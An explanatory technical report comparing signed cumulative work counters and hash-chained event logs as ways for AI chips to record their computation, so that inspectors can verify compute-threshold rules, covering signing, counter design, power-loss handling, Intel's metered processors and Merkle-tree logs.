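# Signed cumulative work counters and itemized event logs for AI chips

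## Why AI chips would keep a record of their work, and the two forms it can take

An AI chip could record its own use with a signed cumulative work counter or an itemized event log. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. A work counter is a single number on the chip that only rises and that totals all the arithmetic the chip has ever done. The chip signs this number whenever somebody reads it. An itemized log is a list in which each entry describes one event or one interval of use and is cryptographically linked to the entry before it.

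Two parties have an interest in such a record. The operator holds and runs the chips and may want to hide some of what they do. The inspector, also called the verifier or auditor, checks the record, perhaps for a regulator or for another state under a treaty. Researchers have proposed both kinds of record, but no current AI chip keeps either one in a form that an inspector could trust if the operator were unwilling to cooperate.

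### Why rules refer to compute

Regulators would like to single out the most capable AI models, but capability is hard to measure in advance. The amount of computation used in training, or "compute", is a rough stand-in. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for using compute: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, states can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be measured.

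The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then takes on extra duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. Providers may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The threshold may change, since Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that it dates from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it.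 A higher threshold would still require measuring compute, as would any rule about which computation counts towards a model.

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them.

Audits of cloud companies would help somewhat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme in which cloud providers calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the chip's peak rate, the share of that rate in actual use (utilization), the active seconds and the number of chips. Providers would report the totals twice a year, supported by billing and utilization records. But those records belong to the company that runs the chips, and if it had something to hide, a small change would be enough. For example, reporting a utilization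 of 30 percent instead of the true 40 would turn 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold. A meter inside the chip would remove the need to rely on the operator's utilization figure.

### Hashes, signatures and keys inside chips

Both records depend on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with that hash. An inspector who holds the hash of a log can therefore tell whether the operator later changed even one digit of the log.

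A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot use that key to sign a new one.

In a metering scheme, the private key sits inside the chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a chip that generates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module. They prefer this to generating the key elsewhere and copying it in, which is less secure. The public key is shared before any measurement takes place. The chip then signs its measurements, and the inspector checks the signatures with the public key. To stop the operator from reusing an old answer, the inspector sends a fresh random number, called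 a nonce, which the chip includes in the message it signs.

A valid signature shows which chip produced a number, but not whether the chip was running the right software at the time. Attestation is a way to check the software. The chip signs a description of its own state, such as the firmware (low-level device software) it has loaded, and a checker compares the description with reference values.

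Attestation is already in commercial use. NVIDIA offers a monitoring service for data-center GPUs called Fleet Intelligence, in which the GPU uses its certificates to sign measurements of its state. A remote NVIDIA service compares these with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. The feature works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper. A pass means that the GPU is genuine and its configuration hasn't been tampered with, but it doesn't show how many operations the GPU has performed.

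### One chip, one day, two records

An imaginary chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. It reaches 40 percent of that rate during training and 10 percent while it answers users' requests or runs tests. An inspector reads its work counter every midnight. The counter's record of the day is one signed reading, which contains the chip's identity, the inspector's nonce, a lifetime total of 9,335.14 × 10^18 FLOP, and the signature. The previous midnight's total was 9,310.00 × 10^18, so the chip did 25.14 × 10^18 FLOP between the two readings.

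The itemized log of the same day might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Event | Work (10^18 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:00–03:00 | Training run A | 4.32 |
| 2 | 03:00–03:10 | Saving a copy of the model | 0 |
| 3 | 03:10–06:10 | Training run A | 4.32 |
| 4 | 06:10–06:20 | Saving a copy of the model | 0 |
| 5 | 06:20–07:20 | Training run A | 1.44 |
| 6 | 07:20–07:30 | Error and restart | 0 |
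| 7 | 07:30–09:30 | Training run A | 2.88 |
| 8 | 09:30–09:40 | Saving a copy of the model | 0 |
| 9 | 09:40–10:00 | Idle | 0 |
| 10 | 10:00–11:00 | Answering users | 0.36 |
| 11 | 11:00–12:00 | Answering users | 0.36 |
| 12 | 12:00–13:00 | Answering users | 0.36 |
| 13 | 13:00–14:00 | Answering users | 0.36 |
| 14 | 14:00–14:30 | Idle | 0 |
| 15 | 14:30–16:30 | Training run B | 2.88 |
| 16 | 16:30–17:00 | Testing the model from run B | 0.18 |
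| 17 | 17:00–19:00 | Answering users | 0.72 |
| 18 | 19:00–19:10 | Idle | 0 |
| 19 | 19:10–22:10 | Training run C | 4.32 |
| 20 | 22:10–24:00 | Training run C | 2.64 |

The chip hashes each entry together with the previous hash, forming a hash chain. The latest hash, called the head, commits to all twenty entries.

The last column adds up to 25.14, the same as the rise in the counter. Unlike the counter reading, the log also shows that 12.96 of this work went into run A and 6.96 into run C, and that the chip was idle for an hour.

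At this pace, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 400,000 chip-days, for example 4,000 chips running for 100 days, even if all of the work goes into a single model. So an inspector would be dealing with thousands of these records at once.

### What the hardware can do in 2026

AI chips already count their operations. O'Gara and colleagues describe performance counters as a standard feature for debugging and profiling. Ansari reports that the counters on NVIDIA's H100 track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power.

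Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host, meaning the server that contains the GPU, running software with administrator rights, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. In an inspection, that server belongs to the operator, who could therefore tamper with the counts. They add that even the H100 has no sealed logging, so the itemized record has no trustworthy base on the chip either.

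Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Intel has shipped a metering feature, but in server processors. Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread.

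Ansari distinguishes three architectures for the meter:

- **Embedded security blocks.** Thousands of small circuits sit all over the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The strength of the design is redundancy. Its weakness is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.
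- **A guarantee processor.** In this design, known as FlexHEG, one auxiliary processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but it is also a single point of failure, and the published work does not yet address what the detour would cost in performance.
- **Adapted performance counters.** This is the cheapest path because the counters exist already. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator, since firmware interfaces give access to the counters.

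Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international verification. The choice also affects which kind of record is possible. An allowance that runs down can support a total of the work done but keeps no history. A processor that monitors instructions and data transfers could plausibly write log entries too.

The closest vendor product, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, is only loosely similar. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States, to help combat smuggling. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Its purpose in this program is to verify the identity and location of chips, not to measure how much work they have done.

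The usage data come from a software agent on the host. The agent's documentation (NVIDIA, 2026) lists power, temperature, clocks, utilization, memory and error events, but no lifetime total of operations. An inspector could estimate work from utilization and time, but the figures would have passed through the operator's own server. When NVIDIA first announced the software, as an opt-in service, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology".

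The itemized form, at least, has working software. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) built a hash-linked, append-only record of hardware measurements that an outsider can audit offline without trusting whoever produced it. They designed it for benchmark results. They conclude that, to withstand a privileged attacker, such a record must be combined with a hardware root of trust, a protected component whose keys everything else relies on. An AI chip would have to supply that component before an inspector could use either form of record.

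Some researchers avoid relying on the chip to report its own work. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) hashes an AI cluster's data traffic with off-the-shelf devices outside the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that GPUs draw. Monfared and colleagues send a GPU timed puzzles and infer from the delays how busy it is, and they call the results heuristic indicators rather than proofs. These methods are useful where nobody trusts the chip, but none gives an inspector the chip's own count of its operations.

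### The trust assumption and the four tests

Everything that follows assumes that the meter counts correctly and that nobody has extracted the private key from the chip. These are strong assumptions, because an operator that has the chips can attack them physically, and O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against such attacks as an open research problem. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that existing hardware also lacks the firmware to attest to workloads in this way.

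The comparison assumes that the meter and the key are intact because a failure of either would ruin both records equally. Someone who has the key can sign any total and any list of entries. Even with both intact, the operator can still choose what to show, and the two records differ in the choices they allow. The assumption covers only amounts of work. A name such as "training run A" would normally come from the operator's software, and a correct meter doesn't ensure that it is true.

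Counters and logs differ in four ways. The first is storage, since a counter takes up the same few bytes after five years as after one day, while a log keeps growing. The second is how easily an operator can leave work out without the inspector noticing. The third is how much they disclose. A list of jobs reveals more than a total does, and Reuel and colleagues warn that tools of this kind could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. The fourth is whether an inspector who comes back months later can reconstruct what the work was for, such as whether the 12.96 × 10^18 FLOP of run A belonged to a model that passed 10^25 FLOP.

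## The signed cumulative counter

Let C(t) be the number of operations a chip has performed from its manufacture up to time t. A work counter stores this number and resumes from it after a power-off. The chip signs the value only on request, so the record is a single current number with no history.

O'Gara and colleagues describe the parts such a counter would need: a secure meter that counts the operations, a monotonic counter that keeps the total while the power is off, and a small cryptographic module that signs the total. They suggest these parts may be enough without a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a chip that can run whole programs), whose extra encryption could slow AI work. But the module signs whatever number it receives, even a wrong one, so the connection between the meter and the module needs as much protection as the signing key.

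### One reading, step by step

A reading takes five steps:

1. The inspector generates a nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip, usually through the operator's server.
2. The chip copies the current count and joins it to its own identity and the nonce.
3. The chip signs all three with its private key and returns them with the signature.
4. The inspector looks up the public key registered for that chip, checks the signature, and checks that the nonce is the one just sent.
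5. The inspector subtracts the count in the previous reading.

For the imaginary chip, step 5 gives 25.14 × 10^18 FLOP for the day. The operator's server carries the messages and can delay or block them, but it can't change the count without invalidating the signature.

The first reading serves as a baseline because there is no earlier reading to subtract from it, but it can still be informative. If an operator declares a chip new and its counter stands at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the chip has already done the equivalent of about 87 days of training at 40 percent of a 10^15 FLOP/s peak.

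Without a nonce, the operator could hand over Monday's signed value on Friday. Because the count only rises, the old value can't overstate the chip's total work, but it leaves out any work done since Monday, which a cheating operator would want to hide.

The nonce also lets the inspector date the reading without a clock on the chip. The count must come from some moment after the inspector sent the nonce and before the answer arrived. If the inspector allows one minute, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s can add at most 6 × 10^16 FLOP in that time, or about 0.2 percent of the imaginary chip's work for the day. A chip that dated its own readings would need a trustworthy real-time clock, and O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker might try to slow such a clock by changing the conditions around it or interfering with its power supply.

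All of this assumes that the chip copies the count after the nonce arrives. If it signed a saved copy from several hours earlier, the signature would be valid and the nonce fresh, but the count would be out of date.

Two readings give the total for the interval and therefore the average rate, which for the imaginary chip is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 29 percent of its peak. Because the chip signs nothing between readings, they don't show when in the interval the work was done. The same total would fit a chip that ran at full speed for seven hours and then stood idle, or one that ran at 29 percent all day.

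*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists total compute in FLOP and processing speed in FLOP/s among the quantities an international agreement could limit. A work counter suits a limit on total compute because each reading includes all the work done since the previous one. It is much weaker for a limit on speed, because it gives only the average speed between readings, which can't rule out short bursts. More frequent readings would help, but they would also reveal more about the operator's business.

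### What counts as work

The designer of a counter has to decide exactly what it adds up. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the same difficulty in reporting, where developers who wanted to make verifiable claims about their hardware use had no standard form that allowed comparison between organizations.

Much of the trouble comes from number formats. AI chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, among others. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak rates of NVIDIA's A100 chip. Its ordinary cores can do 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its tensor cores, which specialize in multiplying matrices, reach 312 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

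Imagine three A100s that run at these rates until each has done 1.12 × 10^18 operations. The 16-bit chip needs one hour, the 32-bit chip 16 hours, and the 8-bit chip half an hour. If each draws a steady 300 watts, their counters would rise by these amounts:

| Unit of the counter | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations (10^18) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
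| Floating-point operations (10^18) | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Operations × bits (10^18) | 18.0 | 35.9 | 9.0 |
| Tensor-core operations (10^18) | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Active time (hours) | 1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.15 |

The 16-bit and 32-bit chips have done the same number of FLOP, but the 32-bit chip has done twice as much work weighted by bits and has been active 16 times as long. A counter of tensor-core operations would read zero for the 32-bit chip.

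The 8-bit chip has done no FLOP, because integers aren't floating-point numbers. If a rule counted only FLOP, an operator could escape it for any work that could run on integers. A former US reporting requirement, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, closed this gap by counting "integer or floating-point operations".

Bit-weighting is another way to handle the difference between formats. US chip export rules use it in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. The A100's TPP is 4,992 in both its 16-bit (312 × 16) and 8-bit (624 × 8) tensor-core formats. TPP measures what a chip could do, but a work counter could weight the operations a chip performs in the same way, adding 16 for every 16-bit operation and 8 for every 8-bit one.

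Such formulas go out of date. Until 2006, US export rules rated computers by a formula that included operations on short numbers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials concluded that the formula had not kept up with computer design and did too little to distinguish commodity systems from high-end ones. Its replacement counted only floating-point operations on long numbers. AI then made short formats important again, and TPP counts operations on them. A work counter built into silicon might have to remain in use through a similar change.

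Energy and active time are easier to measure but less informative about the amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the chip's voltage and where the data are stored. Measurements on an older generation of chip technology ranged from 0.03 to 100 picojoules for a single arithmetic operation or on-chip memory access. Active time does not measure how intensively the chip is working. In the imaginary chip's day, an hour of training contains four times as many operations as an hour of answering users.

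One practical solution is to keep a separate total for each number format and sign the totals together. Eight totals of 12 bytes each would take 96 bytes. The inspector could then apply whatever weighting the rule calls for, even if regulators adopted it after the work was done. O'Gara and colleagues also want secure meters to cover tensor-core use, total instructions, and the volume of data that moves through memory and off the chip.

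Even a perfect count of FLOP may differ from a developer's honest figure. A chip counts the operations it executes, while developers often estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. That estimate covers only the operations the method requires in principle. Real training runs also repeat some calculations to save memory and redo others after a crash, so an inspector should expect the chip's count to be somewhat higher than the developer's estimate.

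### How wide the number must be

Computers usually store large whole numbers in 64 bits, which can hold values up to about 1.84 × 10^19. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs that many operations in 18,447 seconds, or about 5.1 hours. A chip ten times faster takes about half an hour.

An ordinary 64-bit counter then starts again from zero, which breaks the subtraction. The imaginary chip did 25.14 × 10^18 FLOP in a day, but the inspector would see a rise of only 6.69 × 10^18 and miss 73 percent of the work. By then the chip's lifetime total would be 9,335.14 × 10^18 FLOP, and the counter would have restarted 506 times.

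The width needed follows from the highest total the chip could ever reach:

- Five years contain about 1.58 × 10^8 seconds.
- At 10^15 FLOP/s throughout, the chip would do about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.
- 77 bits hold values up to 1.51 × 10^23, which is slightly too few, so the counter needs 78 bits.

Memory comes in bytes of 8 bits, so 10 bytes would be enough. A 12-byte (96-bit) counter would take about 2.5 million years to overflow at the same speed. The designer could also count in units of a billion operations. The five-year total would then fit into 48 bits, and a small register could hold the remainder.

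Counters of slower events do not have this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests an increment-only counter, with "an overflow-resistant maximum size", of the clock cycles that a device runs without properly signed firmware. At two billion cycles per second, a 64-bit counter would take 292 years to overflow. Such a counter could be useful alongside a work counter, because any increase would show the inspector that software of unknown origin had been running on the device.

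The meter can also count all of an instruction's operations in one step. For example, an instruction that multiplies a 16 × 16 block of numbers by a 16 × 8 block performs 4,096 operations, counting each multiplication and addition, so the meter can add 4,096 when the chip executes it.

### Keeping the count through a power cut

Storing the number permanently is harder than making it wide enough. Fast on-chip memory (SRAM) can keep up with the arithmetic but goes blank without power. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow to write and wears out, often after 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites of the same location. O'Gara and colleagues consider several ways of combining them:

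- **A capacitor.** The count stays in SRAM. When the power fails, a capacitor supplies enough energy to copy it to flash.
- **A flash write for every increment.** This needs no capacitor and is exact, but it works only for quantities that change slowly. A count of arithmetic operations changes far too fast.
- **Rounding up at start-up.** The chip adds a fixed amount to the saved value each time it boots, to cover work that it may not have saved.
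- **Regular backups with a capacitor.** The chip copies the count to flash about once an hour, and the capacitor saves the latest value if the power fails in between.

They warn designers that an operator could choose when to cut the power. With hourly backups and no other protection, the operator could switch the chip off 59 minutes after each start. The count would return to its old value every time, so it would include almost none of the work.

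Rounding up by a large enough amount removes this incentive. With hourly backups, the chip would have to add 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at each start, the most it could have done in an hour. Power cuts would then never lower the count, but the rounding would penalize honest operators. One restart a day could inflate the imaginary chip's total by up to 14 percent. Saving every minute would reduce the error to about 0.2 percent but would require 2.6 million writes in five years. The chip could spread these over a few hundred flash locations, taking up only a few kilobytes.

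Combining the capacitor with an hourly backup avoids the penalty and needs only about 44,000 writes in five years. If the operator disabled the capacitor, the backup would limit the loss to an hour of work per power cut. But the operator could repeat the cut, so the capacitor has to be inside the tamper-proof part of the chip.

O'Gara and colleagues also mention counting by burning tiny fuses one after another. A burnt fuse can't be restored, so the counter is very hard to turn back, but they consider it practical only for rare events. A very coarse work count might be feasible, since one fuse for every 10^20 FLOP would mean about 1,600 fuses in five years. The burnt fuses would set a minimum for the total even if someone rewrote the flash.

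### Intel's metered processors

Intel has sold processors with counters of roughly this kind. Its On Demand program let owners of certain Xeon server processors pay to activate features already built into the chip, such as accelerators for moving or encrypting data. Customers could pay once or according to use, and the second option required a meter in the processor.

Intel (2022) documented the result, a small block of data called a meter certificate:

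| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Block label | 4 | The letters MTDB |
| Version | 4 | Which set of counters the block contains |
| Processor number | 8 | The identity of the individual processor |
| Counter unit | 4 | Length of one tick, by default 1,000 milliseconds |
| Length | 4 | Size of the counter data |
| Reserved | 8 | Unused |
| Reference label | 4 | The letters MMRC |
| Reference counter | 4 | Ticks during which the processor has had power |
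| Feature code | 4 | A code such as CC02, one for each metered feature |
| Feature counter | 4 | Ticks counted for that feature |

The last two fields repeat for each feature, so a certificate with six features is 88 bytes long. If the reference counter rises by 86,400 between two readings and a feature's counter rises by 7,200, the processor had power for 24 hours and the meter recorded two hours of use for that feature.

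These counters measure how long a paid feature has been enabled, not how many operations it performed. Box (2022) explained in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, which added support for the certificate to Linux, that the measurements were there to support Intel's pay-for-use model. Narrow counters are enough for measuring time. A 32-bit counter with one-second ticks lasts 136 years, whereas a 32-bit counter of FLOP would overflow in about four microseconds on a chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

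Intel's signing procedure is close to what an inspector would need. It used SPDM, an industry protocol that lets a device prove its identity and state. The processor computes a SHA-384 hash of the memory region that holds the meter certificate. On request, it signs the hash with ECDSA P-384, a widely used signature method. The other party reads the certificate, hashes it and compares the result with the signed hash. In SPDM, a request for signed measurements includes a nonce.

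The signed figures could still be hours old. Box (2024) wrote that the processor updates the attestable certificate only every eight hours, and added a way to read the current values, but without attestation. That delay may be harmless for billing, but on an AI chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, a reading could omit up to 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP, more than the imaginary chip does in a day. The missing work would appear in a later reading, but an inspector who needed the total at a given moment would have the wrong number.

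The reference counter is worth copying. An AI chip could sign its powered-up time together with its work total, so that the inspector could distinguish a chip that stood idle from one that was switched off. The inspector could also check the work total against the powered-up time multiplied by the peak rate, which it can't exceed.

The program appears to be over. Intel archived the program's public code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that the company had also removed most of the documents from its website. The fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors had the feature, but the Xeon 6 does not, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits they had already bought, so the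 program's end is weak evidence about whether the metering worked.

### Counters that look similar

Existing chips and proposals contain several other counters that an inspector could mistake for a work counter:

| Counter | What it counts | Direction | After a power-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counter | Operations over the chip's life | Up | Continues |
| Performance counter | Operations, memory accesses and other activity | Up | Typically restarts |
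| Usage allowance | Operations still permitted | Down | Starts at zero |
| Sequence counter | Messages, licenses or log entries | Up | Continues, if stored permanently |

Performance counters may count the right thing, but users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues would allow a secure meter to be reset only in agreed circumstances, such as a license renewal.

Energy totals on current GPUs show the problem with a counter that can be reset. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* is a software function that returns a GPU's total energy use since someone last reloaded its driver, the program through which the server controls it. Suppose an inspector reads 5 kilowatt-hours. During the following week, the operator uses 40 kilowatt-hours on a hidden job, reloads the driver and uses 8 on declared work. The inspector then reads 8, subtracts 5 and gets 3, although the GPU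 used 48 that week. The inspector can't detect the reset from the two readings.

The usage allowance in the embedded security blocks described earlier counts down instead of up. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that sets the allowance to zero whenever the power comes on. The chip cannot work until the block receives a valid license, which raises the allowance by a set amount.

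For a signed reading, the inspector sends the nonce and the chip signs the reading. In Petrie's off-switch, the chip instead generates the nonce, and an outside authorizer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The chip needs only the authorizer's public key, so it holds no secret that an attacker could extract. A signed work counter is more vulnerable to physical attack because it depends on a private key inside the chip.

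The allowance also works better when power is cut. Switching the chip off erases the remaining allowance, so the operator loses by doing it, and the block doesn't need permanent memory to store the number.

However, the allowance is a poor record of work. Suppose the authorizer issues a license for 30 × 10^18 operations and the chip performs 25.14 × 10^18 before it restarts. The restart erases the remaining 4.86 × 10^18, so the authorizer knows that the chip performed at most 30 × 10^18 operations, but not how many. Adding up all the licenses therefore gives only an upper limit on the chip's lifetime work.

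Petrie's paper also contains a sequence counter. In a variant without random numbers, each block builds its nonce from its own identity and the number of licenses it has used so far. The block records each license by permanently changing one bit, and about 2,000 bits are enough for daily licenses over five years. The count rises by one whether the license covers a thousand operations or 10^19, so it does not measure the amount of work. It shows order and gaps, so a sequence counter can also number the entries of a log.

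## The itemized hash-chained log and what it costs to keep

The itemized log links its entries in a hash chain. If e_i is entry number i, the hash that the chip computes after it is

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ e_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means the chip joins the two pieces of data end to end before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed public value, h_0. The head is the most recent hash in the chain.

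### Altering one entry

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's work in units of 10^16 FLOP, and keeps the last three digits. The table applies it to the first four entries of the imaginary chip's log, with h_0 = 0. After the chip has signed the head, the operator reduces entry 3 from 432 to 144 to make training run A look smaller.

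| Entry | Original work | Original hash | Altered work | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| 2 | 0 | 024 | 0 | 024 |
| 3 | 432 | 600 | 144 | 312 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 184 |

The chip signed a head of 200. The inspector recomputes the chain from the entries the operator hands over, gets a head of 184, and rejects the log because the two don't match.

The operator could easily cheat the toy function by also changing entry 4 from 0 to 16, which would return the head to 200. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change with SHA-256.

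Anyone can compute hashes, so an operator who alters entry 3 can recalculate the hashes from there on and present a consistent log. The inspector catches the change only by comparing the recalculated head with one that the chip signed. The mismatch doesn't show which entry changed, but earlier signed heads can narrow it down. If the chip had also signed the second hash, 024, the inspector would know that entries 1 and 2 were intact.

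### What one entry describes

The designer has to decide what counts as an event. This choice largely determines how big the log is, what the chip must be able to observe, and what an inspector can learn from the log.

The smallest practical unit to log is the kernel, a small program that the GPU runs to do one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. A training run launches enormous numbers of kernels. Each log entry could give the kernel's name, input sizes and start time. The chip can detect all of this itself because it has to receive the kernel to run it.

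A much coarser log would record only when each job starts and ends. It would be short and easy to read, but a chip does not group its work into jobs. The operator's software would have to declare each job's start and end, and the chip could confirm only how much work it did between them.

An hourly total is like a counter reading that the chip takes by itself. A 200-byte entry could hold the eight 12-byte totals by number format described in the previous section, with over 100 bytes left for times and data volumes. The chip would need a trustworthy clock to write an entry every hour. Without one, it could write an entry after every 10^18 operations, but the entries would then show the order of the work and not its timing.

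Entries can also describe data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which develops the guarantee-processor design, describes a log entry that records the size and a 32-byte hash of data entering a cluster from outside. A hash of the chip's memory would be just as short, but the operator would also have to keep the memory contents, up to 80 GB for each hash on an H100.

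An inspector can add up kernel entries to get hourly totals, but can't recover the entries from the totals. A regulator who is unsure which questions will matter later therefore has a reason to ask for kernel-level entries. The main drawback is the extra storage they need.

### Proving one entry without sending the rest

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is inefficient because the inspector has to go through every entry between it and the head. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to the log takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB of data.

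Their alternative, the history tree, arranges the hashes in pairs. The basic structure is a Merkle tree, which is also how Trillian, a program for running verifiable logs, stores its records according to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. For a log with four entries, it works like this:

1. The chip hashes the four entries separately, giving a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q.
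3. It hashes p and q together to get the root, which it signs. The root takes the place of the head.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the entry with d and p. The inspector hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the signed root. The operator doesn't have to send entries 1, 2 and 4.

A proof requires two hashes for a log of four entries and three for a log of eight, and each further doubling adds one more. The proof therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, written log n. A log of 80 million events requires 27 hashes per proof. The proofs in Crosby and Wallach's prototype averaged 3,100 bytes, partly because they also carried data that made the log searchable.

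The tree also lets an inspector check that an operator has only added to a log since the last visit. The operator sends enough hashes for the inspector to rebuild both the old root and the new one. These proofs took 1,200 to 2,500 bytes, with up to two million events between the two roots. With a plain chain, the inspector would have to process every new entry.

In return, the tree needs more space and about two hashes per entry on average instead of one, plus a few more whenever the chip signs the root. In the prototype, the events took up 14.0 GB and the tree added 13.6 GB. The overhead was so large because the events were short lines of text. For 1 KB entries, two 32-byte hashes per entry would add about 6 percent.

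For AI chips, a Merkle tree is probably worth using instead of a chain if the log is long. A chip that writes ten entries per second produces about 316 million a year, and the proof for each entry would take 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. An inspector could check 1,000 random entries of 1 KB each by downloading about 2 MB, including the proofs. If the chip writes one entry an hour, or 8,766 a year, a chain is good enough because the inspector can download the whole log.

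### What has to sit on the chip

A chip can maintain an itemized log that is too big for it to store. To extend the chain, it needs only the current head, which takes 32 bytes, and a sequence counter to number the entries, which takes another 8. The chip can pass each finished entry to the server, and the operator can keep it on ordinary disks. An operator who alters an entry can no longer produce a log that matches the head.

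The hash-chained log needs 40 bytes of permanent on-chip storage, however long it becomes. A work counter needs 12 to 16 bytes, so the log takes 24 to 28 bytes more. A hash tree needs more than either, because the chip has to store one hash per level to add new entries. After a year of ten entries per second, those hashes take up less than 1 KB.

The chip can leave these extra hashes to the operator. *Aquareum* (Homoliak and Szalachowski, 2020) builds a transaction ledger this way. The operator stores the ledger, and a small program in a trusted execution environment checks every update. For each batch of transactions, the operator supplies the part of the tree the program needs. The program verifies that this part matches the last root, adds the batch, and signs the old and new roots as a pair.

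Hashing needs little silicon. A basic SHA-256 circuit processes 64 bytes in about 65 clock cycles, or roughly 1 GB per second at 1 GHz. Every log discussed here produces data much more slowly than that on a single chip.

The idea that logs overwhelm chips may come partly from a calculation by Petrie and Aarne. As a rough estimate, they assume that a chip processes 10 kernels per second and that 1 KB is enough to describe each one. One chip would then produce 10 KB of logs per second, a cluster of 100,000 chips 1 GB, and a cluster of a million 10 GB. They point out that 10 GB per second is faster than a solid-state drive can write and would fill a device's working memory almost at once.

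This limit applies when every chip keeps a copy of the whole cluster's log so that the chips can check rules themselves. An inspector who reads the records afterwards doesn't need those copies, so each chip can log only its own 10 KB per second, whatever the size of the cluster.

Petrie and Aarne would also like the guarantee processor to have enough permanent memory for months of logs. Three months at 10 KB per second is 79 GB, which would require a separate flash chip on the board. They suggest pairing this flash chip, which need not be fully trusted, with a small secure memory that reveals any changes to the flash chip's contents. The entries and the head are again kept separately, but the entries are a little closer to the chip.

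### How much the entries take up

Ten kernels per second is a low estimate. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent has run for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs to diagnose training slowdowns. The system records the name, start time and duration of every kernel. Each GPU produced between 10,000 and 100,000 kernel events per minute, or about 170 to 1,700 per second.

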